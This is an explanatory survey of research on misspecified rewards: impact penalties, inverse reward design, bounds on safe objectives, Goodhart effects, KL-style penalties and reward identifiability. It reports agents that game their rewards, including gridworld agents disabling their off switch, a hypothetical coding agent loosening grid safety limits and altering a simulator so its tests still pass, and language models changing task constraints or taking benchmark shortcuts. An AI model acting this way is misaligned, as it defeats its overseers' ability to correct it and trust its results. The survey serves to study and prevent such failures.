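An agent can be made to limit its effects without a list of what to protect. Pushing a box into a corner or breaking a machine makes many possible goals harder to achieve, and a correct reward would probably include some of them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use this idea in a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent learns how well it could do under each of several auxiliary reward functions, and pays a penalty for actions that change these values.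 Its reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(s, do nothing)]

where Qᵢ is the reward the agent could expect if it then pursued auxiliary reward i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary rewards, and after doing nothing it could earn 6 from one and 4 from the other. Pushing a box into a corner lowers the 6 to 3. The change is 3 out of a total of 10, which Turner and colleagues multiply by a default λ of 0.67 to get a penalty of about 0.2. If a slightly longer route around the box changes neither value, the agent will usually take it.

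Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds. They gave each agent 1 point for completing the task and deducted 2 for a side effect that the agent's reward left out. An ordinary Q-learning agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. An agent that used the new penalty and planned nine steps ahead avoided all three, and passed two tests for perverse behaviour that the penalty might cause. The auxiliary rewards were random, so they contained no information about crates or people, and as few as five were enough in the crate test.

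The details of the penalty matter a great deal, as variants of the method showed:

- One variant compared the world with its starting state, and the agent blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone, because the pallet's movement counted as a change.
- Another compared the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to break.
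- A variant that penalised only losses of ability disabled the off switch, since staying on increases what the agent can do.

The version that used Q-learning without planning ahead also disabled the switch at the default setting. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step. Because it could still disable the switch after that step, the two options looked almost the same.

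The designer also has to choose λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and any chance of earning auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

All of this took place in worlds where the agent could observe everything. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that requiring full observability makes existing impact measures hard to apply to advanced agents, which work in open-ended settings they can only partly observe. A more basic objection is that small impact is sometimes the wrong aim. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot carrying boxes past a vase. If the boxes hold equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, the robot should deliver them even if it breaks the vase.

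### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another approach is for the agent to treat the proxy as a clue to what the designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) give the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only dirt and grass, and doesn't think about lava. An agent that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route. But a reward that punished lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so they give no reason to think she is indifferent to lava.

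The method expresses this as a probability. For a given true reward, the chance that the designer writes a particular proxy is proportional to

exp(β × true reward earned in the training environment by an agent using that proxy)

where a larger β means more faith in the designer's skill. The agent works backwards from the proxy to a probability for each possible true reward. Those that differ only in how they score lava stay as likely relative to each other as they were before the agent saw the proxy.

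The agent also needs a cautious way to use this uncertainty. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a cell of lava being worth +10, 0 or −10, and crossing the cell would save two points of travel. The average value of lava is zero, so an agent that maximises expected reward will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the agent judge each step by its lowest plausible reward. That agent treats lava as −10 and goes around.

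In simple simulated tests, this agent avoided lava far better than one that took the proxy literally. It also handled a form of reward hacking in which two sensors' readings had always matched in training but differed on lava. The agent couldn't tell which sensor the designer had meant it to rely on, so it went to a target that both detected. In harder tests, the agent received 50 numbers describing each cell, with no label for lava, and still did better than the literal agent. Both agents did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into the terrain types seen in training, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

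The agent's caution applies to everything new, so it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it should eventually ask the designer about such cases. The method can also fail if the true reward is not among those the agent considers. Systematic mistakes by the designer can cause failures too, because the method relies on the proxy working approximately well in training. The researchers chose the proxies themselves and didn't test how people write rewards. They also had to approximate the probabilities, because an exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer might have written.

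Two follow-up papers keep the same basic assumption. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each training environment, and the program looks for a true reward that would explain them all, so the designer doesn't have to find one proxy that works everywhere. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of candidate rewards whose probabilities a program can approximate. Neither change helps with a feature that is missing from all the training environments and candidate rewards.

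People fill gaps in their instructions with knowledge from elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a worker hired to move boxes would walk around a vase even if the contract didn't mention vases, because law, custom and the worker's reputation add terms to the contract. They conjecture that AI systems will need to draw on such norms too. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents based on language models will spare an animal when shown what they would have to give up to do so. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. An agent may therefore avoid a harm that its instructions don't mention, but how much it will give up to do so can depend on distinctions that the designer never chose.

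### How many bits does a safe objective need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information to write a reward complete enough for a sufficiently capable agent. They study rewards that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Such rewards are attractive because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

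Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which they place between two reference points. The first is the result of a policy chosen with no information about the world or what people want. A robot following such a policy would probably fall over and lie still, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of a very capable agent maximising a reward unrelated to what people want. It might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, which would probably be much worse.

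They proved that a fixed proxy can keep a fully capable agent at or above the threshold V only if the proxy carries at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

Here the baseline q is the average true reward from optimising an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. The part in square brackets is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far safe performance is from the baseline. It grows as good outcomes become rarer and therefore harder to single out.

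An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent trying to produce exactly that outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. The number p is the highest attainability of any outcome. Because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, the proxy needs to list about 1/p good outcomes so that at least one is likely to be attainable.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the part in brackets is

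0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) = 2.82 − 0.49 ≈ 2.3 bits

If p is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. If p is one in a trillion, the bound is about 290 gigabytes. The baseline matters much less. With p at one in a million, making the baseline 100 times smaller raises the bound only from 2.3 million to 5.6 million bits.

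The theorem therefore doesn't establish that safe objectives are impractical unless p or q is extremely small. Even if the formula gives a small result, safety may not be easy, because the result is a minimum and a proxy with that much information could still be unsafe.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the real values are extremely small. They describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, where an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and logs. Specifying one such record might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. The agent might, for example, reduce the number of recorded outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, and alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A designer could forbid this once someone had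 thought of it, but there are too many such failures to list in advance.

### Can the agent generalise from one outcome to another?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If the designer says that a blackout on Tuesday is terrible, the agent learns nothing about the same blackout with one extra line in the log. Neither people's preferences nor reward models' scores are independent in this way. Reward models are useful because they score cases that nobody has rated.

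Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer a second theorem, which groups outcomes into categories. Outcomes in the same category have the same true reward, and the rewards of different categories are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable category. They argue that grouping outcomes may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, the agent can bring about either every outcome in a category or none of them, so the category is no easier to attain than a single outcome in it.

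But the bound depends heavily on assuming that extreme case. Suppose a category contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the bound in the example stays at 2.3 million bits. If their chances are independent, the agent can attain at least one of them in about one in 1,000 cases, and the bound falls to about 2,300 bits. Real categories are probably somewhere in between. An electricity company could keep the lights on through many different sequences of events, and a storm that ruled out some of them would leave others open.

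The number of categories also limits the bound. Whatever the agent does, the outcome falls into one of them, so with M categories at least one has an attainability of 1/M or more, and the factor 1/p can't exceed M. With a million categories, a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the bound can't exceed the 2.3 million bits calculated above. The designer might still need more than that, but the theorem wouldn't prove it. The bound would reach an impractical number only if people's preferences divided outcomes into an enormous number of categories that reveal nothing about each other. This may be true of a future that a very capable agent could reshape in unfamiliar ways, but the coding example doesn't establish it.

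The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes possible, and that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward implies. Designers usually know a great deal about where they will use a system. The grid's engineers know how its equipment can fail, so they don't need a plan for every possible grid.

### Stopping before the proxy fails

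Marklund and colleagues also proved that an agent can benefit from a poor proxy if it optimises the proxy only a little. For any limit on the number of bits, however small, some proxy within that limit improves on the best uninformed policy, as long as the agent stays close enough to its starting behaviour. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It assumes only that the uninformed policies, which look equally good in advance, sometimes differ in true reward.

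The agent in this theorem chooses among policies at random, with probabilities that maximise

λ × expected proxy reward − KL(new probabilities ‖ starting probabilities)

where λ is the pressure to optimise. This has the same form as the KL penalty in RLHF, with λ playing the role of 1/β.

For example, suppose an agent starts by choosing at random from 1,000 policies. Of these, 900 do nothing and score 0 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another 99 are useful and score 1 on both. The last one exploits a loophole, scoring 2 on the proxy and −5 on the true reward. As λ rises, the agent's average true reward changes as follows:

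| Pressure λ | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −0.01 |
| 5 | −2.5 |
| No limit | −5 |

With light optimization pressure, the agent mostly moves from useless policies to useful ones, because there are 99 useful policies and only one loophole. The agent favors the loophole when the pressure is heavy, because its proxy score is high enough to outweigh its rarity.

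The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and some positive λ exist, but it gives no method for finding them and no estimate of the benefit. In the example, a designer who saw good results at λ = 2 and raised it to 3 would lose the entire gain, even though the average proxy reward would still be rising. Limiting the agent also limits what it can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues would prefer safeguards that don't reduce its capability.

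Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents could keep learning what people want while they work, by asking questions or receiving feedback on what they do. Their bound doesn't apply to such agents, because it assumes the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. They leave open when continued updating would prevent a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a partial answer. In their model, updating works only if the designer can act before the agent has traded away too much of what the objective leaves out. Many current systems stop learning before release and then act without maximising any explicit reward, and Marklund and colleagues also leave open when these systems are safe.

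## How close must a proxy reward be to the true one?

A proxy reward can include everything people care about and still get some scores wrong. Reward models always do, because developers fit them to a limited number of human judgements. Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its error, or its accuracy at ranking pairs of outputs, on data that resemble its training data. A good result doesn't guarantee a good agent, because reinforcement learning moves the agent towards whatever behaviour the reward model scores highest, and the test data may contain few examples of that behaviour.

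### A small average error and a large regret

Suppose a chatbot can give honest replies, with true rewards from 0 to 0.9, or fabricated ones, with a true reward of 0. In the training data, one reply in 1,000 is fabricated. The reward model scores every honest reply correctly but gives fabricated ones a score of 1, so its average error on this data is only 0.001. An agent that maximises the score will fabricate every reply, so its true reward is 0 and its regret is 0.9. The reward model's average error on the agent's replies is then 1.

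In general, an average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/p on a kind of reply that makes up a share p of the data. To rule out the failure in this example, the average error would have to be below 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. A low enough average error therefore guarantees low regret if the data cover every kind of reply, but how low it must be depends on how rare the rarest kind is. If one reply in a billion were fabricated, the average error would have to be below about one billionth, and a test set of a million replies probably wouldn't contain any fabricated ones.

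Theoretical guarantees often avoid this problem by limiting the worst error instead of the average. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose reward models are too simple to represent the true reward exactly. Its regret bounds assume that the best available model is within a fixed distance of the true reward for every situation and action, and its main guarantees require the agent to be given that distance in advance. Nobody can check that the error stays within that distance for every reply a chatbot might give.

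Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the result of training. They trained ten reward models on preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each one. They then used each model in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies. More accurate proxies generally produced better agents. The rank correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, which draws several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty. But proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret.

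For PPO, the most informative test was whether the proxy could distinguish very good replies from middling ones, while for best-of-n it was whether it could distinguish middling replies from poor ones. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which moves the agent towards better replies and so makes errors in ranking the best ones matter more.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the replies the agent is likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time is proportional to the variance of those scores raised to the power −1/3. Suppose the agent gives two replies equally often. If one reward model scores them 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25. If another scores them 0.50 and 0.51,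 the variance is 0.000025 and the lower bound is about 22 times higher, though both reward models rank the replies correctly. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore improve an agent more slowly than a much less accurate one. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

The variance depends on which replies the agent tends to give, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work badly for another. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predicted best-of-n results, but RLHF results also depended on whether the agent and the reward model came from the same model family. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) had already found that language models did best with moderately accurate reward models.

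### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, this often means that the true reward rises with the proxy at first and then falls. The recommender in the previous section followed this pattern because its proxy omitted two attributes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why this can also happen when the proxy includes every attribute but gives them the wrong weights.

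A policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. Training moves the policy through this solid in roughly the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest.

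Suppose a robot has three actions at each step. Its true reward is 2 for delivering a letter, 1 for picking up litter and 0 for idling. The proxy swaps the first two rewards, giving 1 for a letter and 2 for litter. The robot starts by choosing at random.

| Stage of training | Letters | Litter | Idling | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot stops idling | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
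| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At first the robot picks up litter instead of idling, which raises both rewards. Once it stops idling, its path has reached a face of the solid and has to turn, because the frequency of idling can't fall below zero. From there it can raise the proxy reward only by working on litter instead of letters, which lowers the true reward.

The angle between the directions in which two rewards rise fastest measures how different they are. At 0°, they rank all policies in the same order. If the angle is below 90° and training starts inside the solid, the true reward rises until the path reaches a face. The path then turns, and if its new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward falls. In the example, the angle is 60° before the turn and 120° after it. More training brings more turns, and a larger initial angle makes a harmful turn more likely.

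Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated tasks, including grids, cliffs and randomly generated MDPs, with 30,400 combinations of settings. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The researchers generated the rewards at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often a carefully designed proxy would fail.

### Stopping in time, and what it costs

The same geometry provides a rule for when to stop. The designer first chooses an angle θ that is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

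gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin(θ) × fastest possible rate of gain

where the distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists of frequencies.

In the robot example, the fastest possible rate is 1.41. With θ = 60°, the threshold is 0.87 × 1.41 = 1.22. The proxy's rate of increase drops from 1.41 to 0.71 at the turn, which is below the threshold, so the robot stops there, where its true reward is highest. If the designer wrongly assumed that the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would be 0.48, and the robot would continue until its true reward had fallen back to 1.

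Karwowski and colleagues proved that the rule prevents a fall in the true reward if θ is large enough, and it did so in all their experiments. But stopping early also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task. The rule stops training as soon as any reward within the angle θ would begin to fall, although most of the others would still be rising. If the robot's proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the turn would have earned 1.67 instead of 2, a loss of 17%.

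The true reward fell in only about one in five experiments, so an agent that ignored the rule would often have done better. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding such a fall is essential. The rule also requires an estimate of the occupancy measure, which can be noisy and require a lot of computation in large tasks. The designer could estimate θ by having experts judge some outcomes directly.

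### Errors with heavy tails

Chatbot developers usually rely on a KL penalty to keep the agent close to its starting policy, where the reward model is most trustworthy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors.

The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If this chance is t^(−2) for t above 1 under the starting policy, an output from that policy has an error above one million with probability q = 10^(−12).

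Now suppose the agent gives these outputs a total probability of w = 0.001 and scales down all the others equally. Each has an error above one million, so they add more than 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is

w ln(w/q) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/(1 − q)) = 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02

Even with a β of 1,000, the penalty would be only about 20. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the average true reward stays the same.

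If the agent instead gives a probability of one millionth to outputs with errors above one billion, the proxy still rises by at least about 1,000, but the divergence is about 700 times smaller. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that for any heavy-tailed proxy with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy can be only slightly better than the starting one.

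With light-tailed errors, the penalty works much better. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), outputs with errors above one million are so rare that giving them a probability of 0.001 produces a divergence of about 1,000. The penalty then grows in proportion to the gain. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit.

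Even light-tailed errors can make optimization fail if they are not independent of the true reward. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores outputs correctly if their true reward is above 1 or below −1, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the mediocre outputs in between. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Yet the highest proxy scores mostly go to mediocre outputs with large errors, and as the agent selects for ever higher scores, its average true reward returns to zero.

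To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences generated by the chatbot Llama looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether its scores for random strings of text were also light-tailed. The researchers then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. If an agent used the highest-scoring input they found 1% of the time, its divergence would be about 13, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

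These measurements suggest that the two models don't have the heavy-tailed errors that defeat a KL penalty, although a better search might find more extreme scores. The researchers could measure only the proxy's scores, not its errors. The true reward can also fall when the errors are not heavy-tailed, as it did in earlier experiments on overoptimising reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors were not independent of the true reward.

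The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A designer can also rule them out by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce a new error. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Proxies that are right about ordinary behaviour

Designers often choose a proxy because it matches the true reward in the situations they are used to. Average speed, for instance, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. *Correlated Proxies* therefore defines a proxy as a reward that has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ by any amount. In a traffic simulation, self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic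 on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The paper recommends two changes to the usual KL penalty. One is to compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, instead of only their choices in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy favoured cheaper treatment, giving slightly less insulin seemed a small change at each step but moved patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

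The other change is to replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

D = sum of (new frequency)² / (base frequency) − 1

This grows much faster when the agent does something that the base policy almost never does. For the shift of 0.001 towards outputs with errors above one million, the KL divergence is 0.02, but D is about one million. (The paper's guarantee doesn't cover that example, because errors with a tail of t^(−2) have infinite variance and so no defined correlation.)

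The researchers compared the penalties in five simulated tasks. The table shows the true reward, with the scores for traffic and glucose in thousands. In the RLHF task, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
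| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the base policy. The chi-squared penalty was better than the KL penalty in all five tasks, but only slightly in RLHF, where an episode lasts one step and comparing states makes no difference. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a designer couldn't do in practice. In the RLHF task, they didn't train an agent directly on the large reward model because they found that, with enough optimisation, an agent could hack it too.

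### Preparing for the worst proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this definition. Their agent considers every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy, and maximises its result under the worst of them. They worked out this worst case exactly. If g is the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations, the smallest possible gain in true reward is

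r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²)

Suppose r is 0.8 and two policies each raise the proxy reward by one standard deviation, but the first has a D of 2 and the second has a D of 5. The first policy must raise the true reward by at least 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 standard deviations, while the second could lower it by 0.4. The method ranks the first policy higher, although their proxy rewards are equal.

The researchers tested their method on the same five tasks. Its worst-case results were better than those of the chi-squared penalty, and its true rewards remained competitive. The worst-case comparison favored their method because it was trained for the worst case. A fairer test used 1,000 randomly weighted rewards for each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Their method had higher average rewards and less variation than the earlier method over a wide range of correlations.

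A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This assumption rules out implausible rewards and lets the designer see which features an agent could exploit. The second version's advantage shrank when the true reward included features that were missing from training.

Both versions need a value for r, and there is no principled way to choose one yet. The researchers tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen value, the true reward can fall further than the formula allows. The guarantee also covers only policies that stay within states and actions that sometimes occur under the base policy. Outside them, the correlation puts no limit on how low the true reward can fall.

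### Ignoring differences that don't affect behaviour

Worst-case methods can waste effort on rewards that look different but lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, and both lead to the same room. Whether the rewards for the two buttons are 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8, the agent should press the first one, because only the difference between the rewards matters.

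Potential-based shaping is a more general form of this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) keep one reward from each group of rewards that differ only in this way. They prove that if Φ is zero at the start, every policy has the same worst-case result over the smaller set as over the full one. The smaller set helps in practice because the search for the worst reward relies on noisy estimates, and in a gridworld test, a substantial part of each step in the ordinary search went towards changes that couldn't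 affect behaviour.

On eight simulated control tasks and games, the method raised average returns by 17.6% compared with one standard robust method and 39.0% compared with another, with gains on single tasks ranging from 9% to 108%. These returns use the original reward, so they show that training improved, but not how well the agents perform when the training reward is wrong. In a separate test, the researchers disturbed the training reward of a simulated walking robot so that it could also reward walking backwards. With large disturbances, the robot's return under the correct reward was −188, compared with −260 for the standard method. Without the disturbance, both methods had scored above 2,800. Removing redundant rewards therefore helps, but it doesn't prevent failure when the training reward is badly wrong.

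### Discounting uncertain rewards

An agent can also trust a reward less when there are signs that it might be wrong. In Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, the agent keeps several separate estimates of each action's value and also receives reward ratings from several annotators. It scores an action by

average estimated value / (1 + λ × (α × disagreement among estimates + β × disagreement among annotators))

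where disagreement is a standard deviation, λ sets the overall caution, and α and β weight the two sources. With a total penalty of 3, an action worth 8 scores 8/4 = 2. A less valuable but more certain action, worth 6 with a penalty of 0.5, scores 4, so the agent chooses it.

Singha tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that gave a tempting reward. During the last 100 episodes, an ordinary agent visited the traps 4,290 times and the cautious agent 274 times, or 93.6% less often. The average reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2. Most of the lost reward came from the traps, which the agent was meant to avoid, but reaching the goal earned 10, so the low average suggests that the cautious agent often failed to get there. Counting trap visits alone would miss this failure, because an agent that did nothing would also avoid the traps.

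This test used simulated annotators, and the method assumes that annotators visibly disagree when the reward has large errors. If every annotator liked the same flattering reply, the agent would not act more cautiously. The formula also works as intended only for positive values. An action worth −8 with a penalty of 3 scores −2, so the agent would choose it over an action that is certainly worth −3.

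### Reward hacking in language models

Recent tests of reward models have found uneven errors that an agent could exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of replies in which one was good and the other exploited a weakness in the scoring. The models gave the good reply the higher score in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. Every model had at least one weak category, and several did worse than chance on particular attacks. On an attack called hedge stripping, a model with 3 billion parameters scored the good reply higher in only 21% of pairs. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

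An agent trained on such a reward model has an incentive to find the model's weakest category, so the average across categories is a poor guide to how far training can safely go. *HARVE* didn't measure this directly because its pairs were fixed in advance.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives language model agents tasks that require tools and records how often they exploit a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The rates ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GPT-4o at 0.9%. The two Claude models completed 86% and 88% of the tasks, so they didn't avoid exploits by doing nothing.

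The kind of exploit varied too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially in harder versions. Some models took shortcuts that improved their measured speed or performance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also reported this behaviour in OpenAI's o3.

The benchmark tests finished models, so its rates don't show how often reward hacking occurred during training. A developer may have removed the behaviour before release, or the model may have learned it from a reward that the benchmark doesn't reproduce. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

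## When can no amount of feedback reveal the reward?

Some errors in reward models come from too little feedback, and more feedback would correct them. If a person chooses one of two meals 55% of the time, 20 choices may not show which meal they prefer, but 2,000 almost certainly will.

A reward can remain only partially identifiable even with unlimited feedback. Skalse and colleagues treat each kind of feedback as a function f that turns a reward into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), nobody can tell from this feedback whether the true reward is R₁ or R₂.

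### Two reasons to stop at a café

A commuter can walk straight from home to the office or stop at a café on the way. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the episode ends at the office. Here are two rewards the commuter might have:

| Move | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 5 | 5 |
| Home to café | 0 | 9 |
| Café to office | 10 | 0 |

Under reward 1, the commuter enjoys the walk from the café to the office, and the route through the café is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under reward 2, the commuter enjoys arriving at the café, and the same route is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. The direct route is worth 5 under both rewards, so the best policy in both cases is to go through the café.

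The two rewards differ only by potential shaping, with a potential Φ of 10 at the café and 0 elsewhere. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering the café. It subtracts 10 for leaving one step later, and discounting reduces that 10 to 9.

An agent can pick a route without knowing which reward is right, but a researcher who wants to know why the commuter goes to the café has to identify the reward, and watching more journeys won't help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that this ambiguity comes from the model of behaviour, so a better estimation method can't remove it.

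### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of feedback leave undetermined about the reward, assuming the learning method's model of human behavior is exactly right. In the table, "noisy" means that people make mistakes according to a known formula, such as the Bradley–Terry model, so that worse mistakes are rarer.

| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves undetermined |
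|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy demonstrations in every state | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for moves that never come up |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the rewards for impossible moves |
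| Error-free comparisons of complete episodes | The same as noisy comparisons of complete episodes, plus the scale of the reward and sometimes more |

People who make mistakes reveal more about how strongly they prefer one option than people who don't. Someone who picks A over B 73% of the time values A about one point more, but someone who always picks A might value it slightly more or much more.

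This can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that can play safe, for a reward of 0, or take a gamble with a 50% chance of a win and a 50% chance of losing 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should play safe. In both cases, a person who compares the results without error will rank a win above playing safe and playing safe above a loss, so the comparisons can't show whether the agent should gamble.

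In theory, noise in people's choices would solve this problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person would mistakenly choose the safe result over a win worth 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win worth 9 about once in 8,000. But a designer would need tens of thousands of comparisons of the same two results to use this difference, and would have to trust that the model is accurate for such rare mistakes. So a reward that unlimited data would reveal may still be impossible to learn in practice.

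Comparisons can also fail to reveal a constant added to every reward. Suppose an agent loses a point for every step it takes to reach a goal. If 2 were added to every reward, it would earn a point per step, and the best policy would be to never reach the goal. When people compare clips of equal length, both clips gain the same number of extra points, so their choices are the same under both rewards, but comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the difference.

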